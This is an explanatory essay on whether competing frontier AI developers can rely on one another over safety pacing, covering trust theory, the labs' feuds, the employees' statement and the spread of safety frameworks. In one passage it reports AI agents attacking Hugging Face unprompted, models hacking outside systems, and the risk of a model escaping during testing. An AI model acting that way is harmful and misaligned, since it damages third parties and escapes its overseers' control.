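# Trust between frontier AI developers: whether rival labs can rely on one another on safety

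## The companies, their rivalry and what trust between them means

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Only a handful exist. They sell competing products, recruit from the same small pool of researchers and compete for the same chips. In September 2026, the heads of several labs said publicly that the whole field should slow down, but few labs will slow down much on their own. Each lab therefore has to judge which rivals would keep an agreement, and what could substitute for trust in the others.

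### Where the labs came from

Google DeepMind is the oldest of the main labs. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among the founders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015, and Altman runs it today. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and whose chief executive is Dario Amodei. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now a unit of SpaceX, his rocket company. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Microsoft, a long-standing partner of OpenAI, also train large models. The leading Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. According to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026), Chinese startups made most of the best open models, which anyone can download and adapt.

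These companies have a history of distrust. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not keep itself from developing AI, and that it would then be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Tom's Hardware judges that DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons for founding OpenAI. In another email from the court case, which Tech Emails published, OpenAI's founders told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) DeepMind may have been no friendlier. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Altman had heard DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a huge counteroffer "to try to kill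 it". These emails were private and went to a funder who already feared Google, so their senders had some reason to exaggerate, and the counteroffers were hearsay. Still, the worry that the wrong company would develop AGI first was part of the case for OpenAI from the start.

Anthropic later followed the same pattern. Amodei had worked at Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, and then as OpenAI's vice president of research (The Singju Post, 2025). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic was founded in the hope that a company that built AI carefully could lower the risk from everybody's models as well as its own. Olson writes that Anthropic's leaders left OpenAI because they were so concerned with safety. The people who now run competing labs have often been colleagues, and some of them have fallen out badly.

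### What they compete for, and how close the race is

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and expects the worst from it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that in late September 2026 Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. The labs also compete for researchers, for compute (the chips and data centres on which they train and run models) and for government work. Axios' *AI leaders versus Elon Musk* reports that when Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract in a disagreement over safety measures, xAI and OpenAI stepped in. A lab that insists on a safety measure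 its rivals don't require can lose a customer without changing what that customer gets.

Amodei wrote in his November essay that US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" and would not produce the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes 2026, a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*). That only makes sense if the next lab is close behind. The size of the American lead over China is less clear. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

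In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories include senior staff such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

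### A promise to wait

Suppose Lab A has finished a new model, and its safety staff would like two more months to look into some odd behaviour. Lab B has a model of about the same strength, and its chief executive calls A's and promises to hold that model back for the same two months if A does likewise. If both wait, the safety staff get their time and neither company falls behind the other. If A waits and B releases, A may lose customers, recruits and most of a lead that was only a few months long to begin with. A has to decide whether to wait without being able to see what B is doing.

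Something close to this happened in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for "pacing", which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. Altman replied in a post the same day that OpenAI would do the same (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Anthropic did not need to trust OpenAI, because its commitment did not depend on anyone's answer, even though the exchange looked like a bargain kept on both sides. Lab A's choice is harder because waiting makes sense for it only if Lab B waits too.

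Limits on the speed of progress are mostly of this harder kind. Amodei's plan leaves them to coordination, in which developers adjust their conduct to one another's, either by explicit agreement or because each expects the others to act in a certain way. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within a day of the essay. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that any of them could in theory have slowed down whenever it liked. The proposals, however, depended on the other labs joining in and, to some extent, on government.

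### Trust and reliance

For Lab A's problem, trust means being willing to depend on another party's conduct when that party could gain by letting you down. Philosophers usually require more than this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that people rely on a chair not to collapse and on the weather not to turn suddenly cold, yet many philosophers would deny that this is trust. Much of the discussion goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*, which starts from the fact that nobody can guard everything they care about all the time, and so must leave some of it in other people's custody. If Lab A waits, it leaves part of its lead in Lab B's custody for two months.

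Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by how one may fairly react to failure. A broken alarm clock disappoints its owner, but a friend who breaks a promise has done something worse. Later writers often report Baier as saying that breached trust always amounts to betrayal, but *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that she wrote "betrayed, or at least let down". This milder wording suits companies better. If lab B promises lab A that it will delay a release, then releases two weeks early because its managers overlooked a contractor's deadline, it has let A down. But if B never meant to wait, it has betrayed A, and A should draw very different conclusions about B's next promise.

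For Baier, trust differs from reliance in that one counts on the other party's goodwill. The political scientist Russell Hardin based trust on self-interest instead. In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that InterPARES Trust reproduces, Hardin says that I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. You "encapsulate" my interests in yours. On this account, B only has to want to keep making bargains with A, and need not like A or share its fears.

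Critics answer that this describes mere reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female employees decently because he wants to keep them around for reasons they would hate. He considers their interests just enough to keep them, and they would be wrong to call him trustworthy. The philosopher Lawrence Becker objected that trust based on such calculation comes down to knowledge and power. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* replies that this oversimplifies considerably.

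Some of this dispute makes no practical difference to Lab A, since two months of waiting protect it equally well whether B waits out of conscience or calculation. The motive matters when circumstances change. B has an interest in the relationship only as long as it expects to need A again. If B came to believe that its next model would put it ahead for good, Hardin's kind of trust would fail when A most needed it, while trust based on goodwill might survive. But goodwill is awkward to look for in a company, because it belongs to particular people, who can resign or lose a board vote. The broad definition, which leaves the motive open, is therefore safer for labs, provided they also ask what the other lab's good conduct depends on.

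Hardin observed that trust usually has three parts: A trusts B *to do X*. Lab A may trust Lab B to delay a release but not to report an accident, and it may not trust Lab C to do either. Selective trust means trusting some rivals and not others, based on what is known of each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, past some threshold, the more one monitors and constrains another party, the less one trusts them. If Lab A had an inspector in Lab B's building, it might be willing to wait, but it would be relying on the inspector. Verification, which means checking by evidence that a developer has done what it promised, replaces trust as much as it supports it.

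### What Lab A needs to know about Lab B

*Does B mean well?* The call might be a ploy to hold A back while B catches up, or B's chief executive might be sincerely worried about the same odd behaviour. A can judge this from B's past conduct and from what its own staff know of B's people, many of whom they may have worked with.

Trusting a rival on safety also requires trusting its competence, because a company can sincerely promise to keep a model locked away and then lose control of it. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei reports similar but milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. A company's promise to wait is worth little if its model can escape during testing, or if its managers do not know what their own teams are running. Basu mentions a *New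 York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A rival could attribute that to poor judgement or to misplaced priorities, and would want to know which.

*Do B's incentives let it keep its word?* Even if B's chief executive is honest and able, investors may press for the release of a finished product. OpenAI tried to reduce such pressure when Altman said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it was raising private money the same week, so the pressure had mostly changed form rather than gone away. Incentives can also help B keep a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who announces a plan to lose weight and so risks public censure if the plan fails. Similarly, B would risk more censure by breaking a promise it had made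 publicly.

One bad answer can be enough to make the bargain fail. If Lab B is kind and capable but its investors will overrule it in week three, Lab A is no better off than it would be with a dishonest partner. A might look for a contract or a law to deal with the investors, but for a different partner if B were dishonest.

If Lab A, Lab B and the rest routinely held models back whenever testers found trouble, and each expected the others to do the same, the delay would become a safety norm, meaning a practice that developers expect one another to follow whether or not a law requires it. Hardin (2004) argues that free-riders in a very small, close society face sanctions, so moral commitment and self-interest favour the same conduct. Frontier labs are few enough to resemble such a society. Lab A's sanctions are weak, though, because it can complain in public and refuse the next bargain but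 cannot fine anybody. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the same weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a single page providing for "four layers of controls and auditing", and President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only a start.

### Trust between labs and trust in labs

Whether rival labs can trust each other is a separate question from whether the public can trust them. Three days after Amodei's first essay, Olson argued that the lack of trust in the companies made swift oversight unlikely. Nearly all the distrust in Olson's account comes from outside the labs. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei sincere but noted that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have warned that a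 slowdown brokered by the leading labs could entrench their lead.

If two labs trust each other enough to hold back their products together, a customer or smaller competitor may see two large firms agreeing to restrict supply. The choice of evaluator affects both trust between labs and public trust in them. Anthropic has pointed to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a possible outside assessor, but sceptics in the industry told Olson that METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic would rule it out for competitors. An assessor that satisfies one lab may not satisfy its rivals or the public.

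### Four views

There are roughly four views on Lab A's problem. Some people think acquaintance creates real trust, because leaders who have worked together can tell which of their rivals will keep a promise. Amodei's idea of a "race to the top" is that example works better than agreement, so a lab should adopt the safer practice itself and let recruits, customers and the press push its rivals to match it. A more pessimistic view is that goodwill won't survive competition unless rules bind everyone, because each lab gains by abandoning shared restraint whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma). The fourth view, which motivates embedded evaluators, is that checking can replace trust, so A need not take B's word for anything.

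A person can hold more than one of these views, as Amodei plainly does, but they lead to different advice in particular cases. If lab A rents data centres from lab B, the deal may give each a stake in the other's good conduct, or it may only give B leverage over A. If A discovers a dangerous flaw in its own model, telling B could prevent an accident but could also show B how the model works. The views also differ on whether B would keep a promise to A after learning that a third lab was about to overtake them both. Finally, they differ on whether A and B should make such a bargain at all, given that antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain competition, and on who should set its terms.

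## The view that rivals who know each other can trust each other

The hopeful answer to Lab A's problem is that its chief executive has known Lab B's for years and has a fair idea of whether B will keep its word. Dario Amodei gave roughly this answer in an interview Bloomberg published in June 2026. The interviewer, Emily Chang, reminded him that he and Sam Altman had appeared to refuse to hold hands on stage at a summit in India, and asked how anyone could trust the labs' leaders to cooperate on existential risk. Amodei blamed the awkward moment on a badly organised summit and rejected the question's premise.

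In the transcript *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei says that the "meme that no one trusts each other" isn't right, and that the people building AI vary widely in trustworthiness. He names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a rival he trusts, and says he has known Hassabis for 15 years and worked with him on a number of issues. Anthropic buys compute from Google, and Amodei says "we swap safety ideas all the time".

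He spoke very differently about OpenAI. He said he left because he felt that he couldn't trust the people there, that "their values are not what they say they are", and that he had seen "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty". Disagreements over safety had not been enough to make him leave, he said, since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He described no particular incident, and he did not name Altman in that answer. Bloomberg also released a three-minute clip, *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), which includes the remarks about OpenAI but leaves out the passage about Hassabis, his best example of trust between rivals.

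Amodei's claim is modest and so easier to defend. If Lab A trusts Lab B, and neither trusts Lab C, A and B can still compare notes on dangerous behaviour in their models and take a common position to the government. Amodei wants the trustworthy labs to work together and leave the others little choice but to adopt the same standards. A lab that treats all its rivals as equally untrustworthy loses the chance to cooperate in this way. It also gives them no reason to behave well, because good conduct would not change how it treats them.

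### How acquaintance could produce trust

Acquaintance can give two rivals something to lose, and it can tell them about each other.

Hardin's kind of trust can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose that Lab B gains 1 each time it keeps a bargain and 3 if it breaks one, but that Lab A never deals with B again after a breach. If the probability that another bargain will follow each one is *p*, then keeping them all is worth 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, or 1/(1 − *p*). This is more than 3 only if *p* is above two-thirds. For two companies that expect to deal with each other for decades, *p* is well above that.

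The same calculation shows why AI is a hard case. If breaking the bargain is worth 10 rather than 3, *p* has to be above 0.9. Labs that expect to build AGI soon should expect a growing reward for defecting and perhaps few further bargains. Hassabis told his staff in August 2026 that AGI felt "close at hand", according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Fifteen years of decent dealings are good evidence of how someone behaves when the stakes are ordinary, but weaker evidence of how they would behave when the stakes are this high.

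What rivals learn about each other may be more reliable. Amodei and Hassabis both have a background in neuroscience, so each can probably tell whether the other understands a technical risk or is repeating what an adviser told him. This helps them judge each other's competence more than their honesty. To judge honesty, it is more useful to know people who have worked at the other lab. A researcher who spent two years at Lab B knows whether its managers listen to their safety staff, and can tell new colleagues at Lab A. Such people are common. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) mentions that several top Google researchers, including a co-lead of its Gemini models, had left for competing labs.

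But some people leave a company because they have come to distrust it, so Lab A is likely to hear a gloomier account of Lab B from former employees than B's remaining employees would give. Staff moves can also start disputes between labs. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

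### Hassabis and Amodei at Davos

Hassabis and Amodei had shared a stage in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, in a session chaired by Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*. In the Forum's transcript, the direct praise comes from Amodei, who said that Anthropic and the research side of Google were both led by researchers with hard scientific problems as their "North Star", and that such companies would succeed. Hassabis mostly spoke as if he knew Amodei's views. He said Amodei agreed with him that the industry should do more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and thought that Amodei would also agree on minimum safety standards. Amodei said they had discussed the risks many times.

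Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace of AI development might be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei, who expected AGI sooner, said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. Minton Beddoes pointed out that they could just slow down. Amodei replied that they couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. But if the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition that mattered would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

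One chief executive saying this about another is about as strong as the case for trust between rivals gets. However, Amodei left out OpenAI, Meta and xAI, any of which might have used the time to catch up with Anthropic and Google or to get further ahead. His confidence also depended on a change in American chip policy, so neither man had to act on it.

A less flattering explanation for the warmth is that Hassabis and Amodei shared a rival in OpenAI. The journalist Alex Heath, in Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, got the impression that the industry had decided to "gang up on OpenAI". Hassabis said that OpenAI was putting advertisements into ChatGPT early, and that maybe it needed the revenue. Amodei said that Anthropic didn't need to make money from a billion free users in a "death race" with another large company. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, called Amodei's comments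 "elitist" and "undemocratic". He told Heath that challengers always position themselves against the front-runner, and noted that Hassabis worked for the biggest advertising platform in the world.

Lehane had an obvious interest in this reading, which fits the facts of January fairly well but the later interview less well. By then Amodei was saying that Anthropic had the most revenue and the highest valuation of any AI company, so he no longer needed an ally against a front-runner, yet he still singled out Hassabis for praise. But he still needed Google's compute, and Google had been investing in Anthropic since at least 2023. Friendship and self-interest both gave Amodei reason to speak well of Hassabis, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each contributed.

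Other people who know Hassabis well have reached other conclusions. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby spent more than thirty hours in conversation with him for a biography, *The Infinity Machine*. Mallaby also drew on Hassabis's detractors, among them Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and whom the Council on Foreign Relations describes as estranged from him. According to the publisher, Penguin Random House, Musk has at times regarded Hassabis as an "evil genius". According to a review of the book on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis sees himself both as a pure scientist who values knowledge for its own sake and as Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science fiction novel who is pivotal to a conflict between two intelligent species. The reviewer sees a tension between the two and notes that Mallaby doesn't resolve it. A rival would want it resolved, because a pure scientist might be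 happy to wait two months to understand a model better, while a man who believes that he has a pivotal part to play may find it hard to let somebody else go first.

### Colleagues who fell out

Knowing each other is not enough to make rivals trust each other. If it were, trust in the industry would be strongest among the people who built OpenAI together, but several of them have ended up as enemies.

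Amodei's account of his departure from OpenAI has grown harsher. In its introduction to an interview with him, Fortune (2023) wrote that he quit because he "wanted to build a more trusted model". By 2026 he was talking about dishonesty. People often remember a quarrel as worse once they compete with the other side, so the later version may not be more accurate. But some of the distrust seems to date from his time at OpenAI. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI*, a *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow about whether Altman could be trusted cited notes Amodei made at the time about his dealings with Altman.

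Altman has complaints of his own. Days after Farrow's article appeared, someone attacked Altman's home, and he partly blamed the article. On a podcast that April, he said that "doomerism talk" hadn't helped and criticised the way Anthropic talks about OpenAI. In February, around the Super Bowl, Anthropic had run a commercial that poked fun at OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Axios' *AI infighting hits a boiling point* reports that Altman called the commercial "dishonest". Each man has accused the other's side of dishonesty, Altman over a commercial and Amodei over years of conduct inside a company.

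Musk's break with Altman went to trial. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, when it was a non-profit, and in 2024 he sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he accused them of shifting to making money behind his back. According to California Insider, OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had left in 2018 after the other founders refused him full control, that he had later started a competitor, and that the lawsuit was "sour grapes".

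Emails revealed in the lawsuit suggest that the distrust began early. Ilya Sutskever sent the message about an "AGI dictatorship" to Musk and Altman in September 2017, on behalf of himself and Brockman, while the four were negotiating over who would run a new for-profit company. They had founded the organisation together less than two years before. Sutskever and Brockman worried that the proposed structure could leave Musk in sole control of AGI. They worked closely with Altman, but told him that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements because they didn't understand his "cost function", by which they meant what he was really after.

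The three-week trial in Oakland, California, did not settle who had wronged whom. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The jurors therefore never reached OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk said he would appeal, and that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, not whether they had (The Free Press Journal quotes his post). The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because whether the deadline had passed was a question of fact, and she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, according to Fortune (2026).

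A defender of selective trust can accept all of this. Amodei said that some people deserve trust and some don't, and years of working together are a good way to find out which. He never said that familiarity itself makes people trust each other. But finding out who deserves trust can take too long. Musk had given $38 million, and Amodei had risen to vice president, before either concluded that he had misjudged his colleagues. A lab that discovers halfway through a joint delay that it has misjudged a rival may not be able to recover its lead.

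Distrust does not always prevent agreement. On 12 September 2026 Musk posted "Dario is right" about an hour after Amodei published his essay on pacing, and Altman agreed with the essay 90 minutes later (Berkowitz gives the times). All three could want the same policy without believing each other's promises, because endorsing an essay did not make any of them vulnerable to the others.

### The employees' statement

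Employees, like chief executives, have friends at other labs. In July 2026, employees of several competing companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. They asked the US government for help with "the technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one. According to the statement's website, they reasoned that society may need the option to buy time, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not yet exist.

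The number of signatures grew quickly. A copy of the list from 28 July has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The largest groups came from Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). By early August there were 1,324 signatories, including Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. The differences are larger relative to the size of each company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough count based on LinkedIn figures that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's.

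Mowshowitz found xAI to be the only leading lab conspicuously missing. Amodei was the only head of a leading lab among the prominent signers Mowshowitz listed. But Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Employees of both companies also signed it, although Amodei says he can't trust OpenAI.

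John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose the researchers at Lab A would privately like to wait but believe that those at Lab B are eager to race. Lab A will probably race. If Lab B's researchers are in the same position, both labs race although neither research team wants to. A public list of signatories can correct this mistake without requiring trust, and a private friendship between two chief executives probably could not do this as well.

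These signatures still fall far short of a kept promise. About 4% of the three largest groups' employees had signed, and most of those signers have no say over when a model is released. The wording also allowed for very different beliefs. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that a phrase like "address emerging risks" could refer to models that break out of their test environments or to models that wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz thought that the drafters had been ambiguous on purpose, and were right to be, because more people could sign. So signers can't assume that they would agree with each other on when to slow down.

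The signers also turned to the government rather than to each other. According to experts in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the labs want a neutral party that can check whether a slowdown is happening and hold every company to the same rules. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote of "attempting to build the trust and infrastructure" for a slowdown, which suggests he did not think the trust was there yet. Schulman was more hopeful and wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

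### Whether a friendship can bind a company

Hassabis was running Google DeepMind when Amodei praised him to Chang, in an interview that a photo caption in Egypt Independent dates to 30 April. He stepped down as chief executive on 5 August, seven weeks after Bloomberg published the interview. He became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, formalising a move away from day-to-day management, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, 2026).

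If Lab B's chief executive becomes its chairman during the two-month delay, a successor inherits a promise he didn't make, to someone he may hardly know. Kavukcuoglu may well share Hassabis's views on safety. But he took over when Google's newest model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind schedule and OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models. A lab in that position has more reason than usual to regret a promise to wait.

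Even before August, Hassabis could not have promised much on his own. In a summary of an interview with Mallaby, TBPN Digest (2026) reports that Hassabis calls his relationship with Pichai the most important business relationship in AI, because Pichai takes on the spending commitments for compute. Someone who relies on a superior for tens of billions of dollars can honestly promise what he will argue for in a meeting, but not what the company will do. Boards can also remove a chief executive, as OpenAI's briefly did with Altman in 2023.

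The friendship still has value. Hassabis said he was giving up daily management to concentrate on the big picture, and on 12 September he publicly backed the direction of Amodei's essay, while adding that "the details need working through". An ally who chairs the other lab can still get a worried message to the right person quickly. Friendships between less senior staff may also be more durable than those between leaders. If a dozen safety researchers at Lab A know a dozen at Lab B, they can keep exchanging ideas whoever is in charge, unless their managers forbid it. But neither kind of friendship can stop a board from releasing a model.

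### Whether friends judge each other well

Swapping safety ideas is weak evidence that Amodei is right about Hassabis. An unreliable rival would do it too, because it takes little effort, brings useful ideas back, and looks good.

Suppose Amodei initially saw a 50% chance that Hassabis would keep a promise that required a large sacrifice. If 90% of reliable rivals swap ideas and 80% of unreliable ones do too, learning that Hassabis swaps ideas should raise that chance to only about 53%. But suppose Google had once held back a finished model because Anthropic asked it to, and that 90% of reliable rivals would do this but only 10% of unreliable ones. The chance would then rise to 90%. These figures are invented, but they show why Amodei may learn less from fifteen years of friendly contact than from a single favour that required a large sacrifice. He did not mention any such favour to Chang.

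Rivals can also be too suspicious of each other. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee and later resigned over the dangers of AI. In Axios' *Scoop*, he says that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI", and of China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. His account deserves limited weight because he had been at Anthropic for only four months and still owned equity in OpenAI. Still, few people have seen both companies from the inside, and he gave up his unvested Anthropic shares to leave.

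If Coxon is right, selective trust has a drawback that Amodei did not mention. Believing that Hassabis is trustworthy and OpenAI's leaders are not gives Anthropic a reason to cooperate with Google, but also a reason to take some risk to stay ahead of OpenAI. Mistaken distrust is harder to correct than mistaken trust, which a lab discovers when the rival lets it down. A lab that wrongly distrusts a rival never makes an agreement with it, so it never learns that the rival would have kept one.

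## The view that example works better than agreement

A lab that distrusts its rival may still be able to change what the rival does. In Amodei's "race to the top", Lab A could stop asking Lab B for promises, adopt the safer practice on its own, and put B at a disadvantage if it doesn't follow.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that the phrase means showing that a responsible practice is possible, then using "market-like forces" to get the rest of the industry to adopt it. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

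### How a practice is supposed to spread

Amodei describes the market for researchers in the most detail. Suppose Lab A starts publishing the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. A researcher with offers from both labs chooses A and cites the published tests as a reason. Amodei says he asks such recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Lab B then starts publishing its own tests to stop losing recruits. Lab A no longer has an advantage in recruiting and needs another practice to stand out, which is presumably why Amodei calls this a race.

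Amodei makes a weaker claim about customers and the media, saying only that there is "sometimes" a similar dynamic. For example, a bank that buys models from both labs might ask B why it has no test results to show, or a reporter might ask on the day of B's release. Rivals can also adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques directly, and Amodei thinks detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry. He compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and says people underestimate them because nobody directs them.

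None of this requires trust. A doesn't depend on B keeping a promise, because B hasn't made one. B's chief executive could be a liar who thinks A's safety worries are nonsense, and B would still want to hire good researchers. This is a much more durable basis for influence than the friendship between Amodei and Hassabis, because it doesn't end when one of them changes jobs.

But a rival will do only so much for the sake of recruitment. To use invented figures, suppose Lab B loses five researchers a year because it hasn't adopted some practice, and each is worth $10 million to it. B should then be willing to spend up to $50 million a year on adopting the practice. Publishing test results costs much less than that, but holding back a finished model for two months could cost far more, especially if a third lab releases one in the meantime. Competition for researchers should therefore be good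 at spreading cheap practices but bad at spreading expensive ones, such as the restraint Lab A originally wanted.

B also has to satisfy only the recruits, who can read a published policy but can't see how strictly B's managers apply it. The recruits' reports may be unreliable too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring mechanism and thinks its effects are usually good, but worries that candidates cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The other company would then get a false impression of how much the practice matters to recruits.

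The evidence for the mechanism is Amodei's recollection. He writes of "some responsible or positive practice X" without saying what X was or which company copied it. He is also in a poor position to hear from people who chose another lab because Anthropic's precautions would have slowed their research. They may have told that lab their reason.

People who change jobs can carry practices more directly from one lab to another. VKTR's *A World in Peril*, an article on departures from Anthropic, mentions that the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro had left for OpenAI, where he became head of preparedness, responsible for getting the company ready for dangerous capabilities in its models. He would have known from his own work how Anthropic did things.

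### Whether safety frameworks spread this way

Safety frameworks are the most useful test of the theory, because the documents have dates and anyone can compare them. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first from a major lab, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If tests showed a model reaching the next level, Anthropic had to have that level's safeguards ready or pause.

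| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, make voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and security, without capability thresholds |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | OpenAI announces a preparedness team and says a policy will follow; the British government publishes guidance on "responsible capability scaling" |
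| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a test version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, and xAI a draft, around the deadline set in Seoul |
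| January 2026 | A California law, SB 53, starts to require published frameworks from large frontier developers |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind ended up with the same basic design as Anthropic. Each lab would name some dangerous capabilities in advance, test for them as its models improved, and hold a model back if it crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

The details differed. Instead of using Anthropic's levels, OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, autonomy and persuasion, the last of which was its own addition. It would release only models that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or lower. Google DeepMind used the term "Critical Capability Levels", called its framework exploratory, and gave itself until early 2025 to put it into practice.

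The later frameworks copied less. Meta's first one dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, but left out models that act autonomously in dangerous ways, which Anthropic had covered from the start. xAI's draft applied only to models that were not yet in development.

Rivals did follow a first mover, but governments were pushing all of them at the same time. Before the November 2023 summit, Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI announced its preparedness team a week before the summit opened. Google DeepMind's framework appeared four days before the Seoul commitments. Meta and xAI waited until the deadline. Someone who knew only the summit dates could guess most of the dates in the table.

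Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies may also have a common source. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and was recommending them to developers generally. OpenAI could have got the idea from METR even if it had ignored Anthropic.

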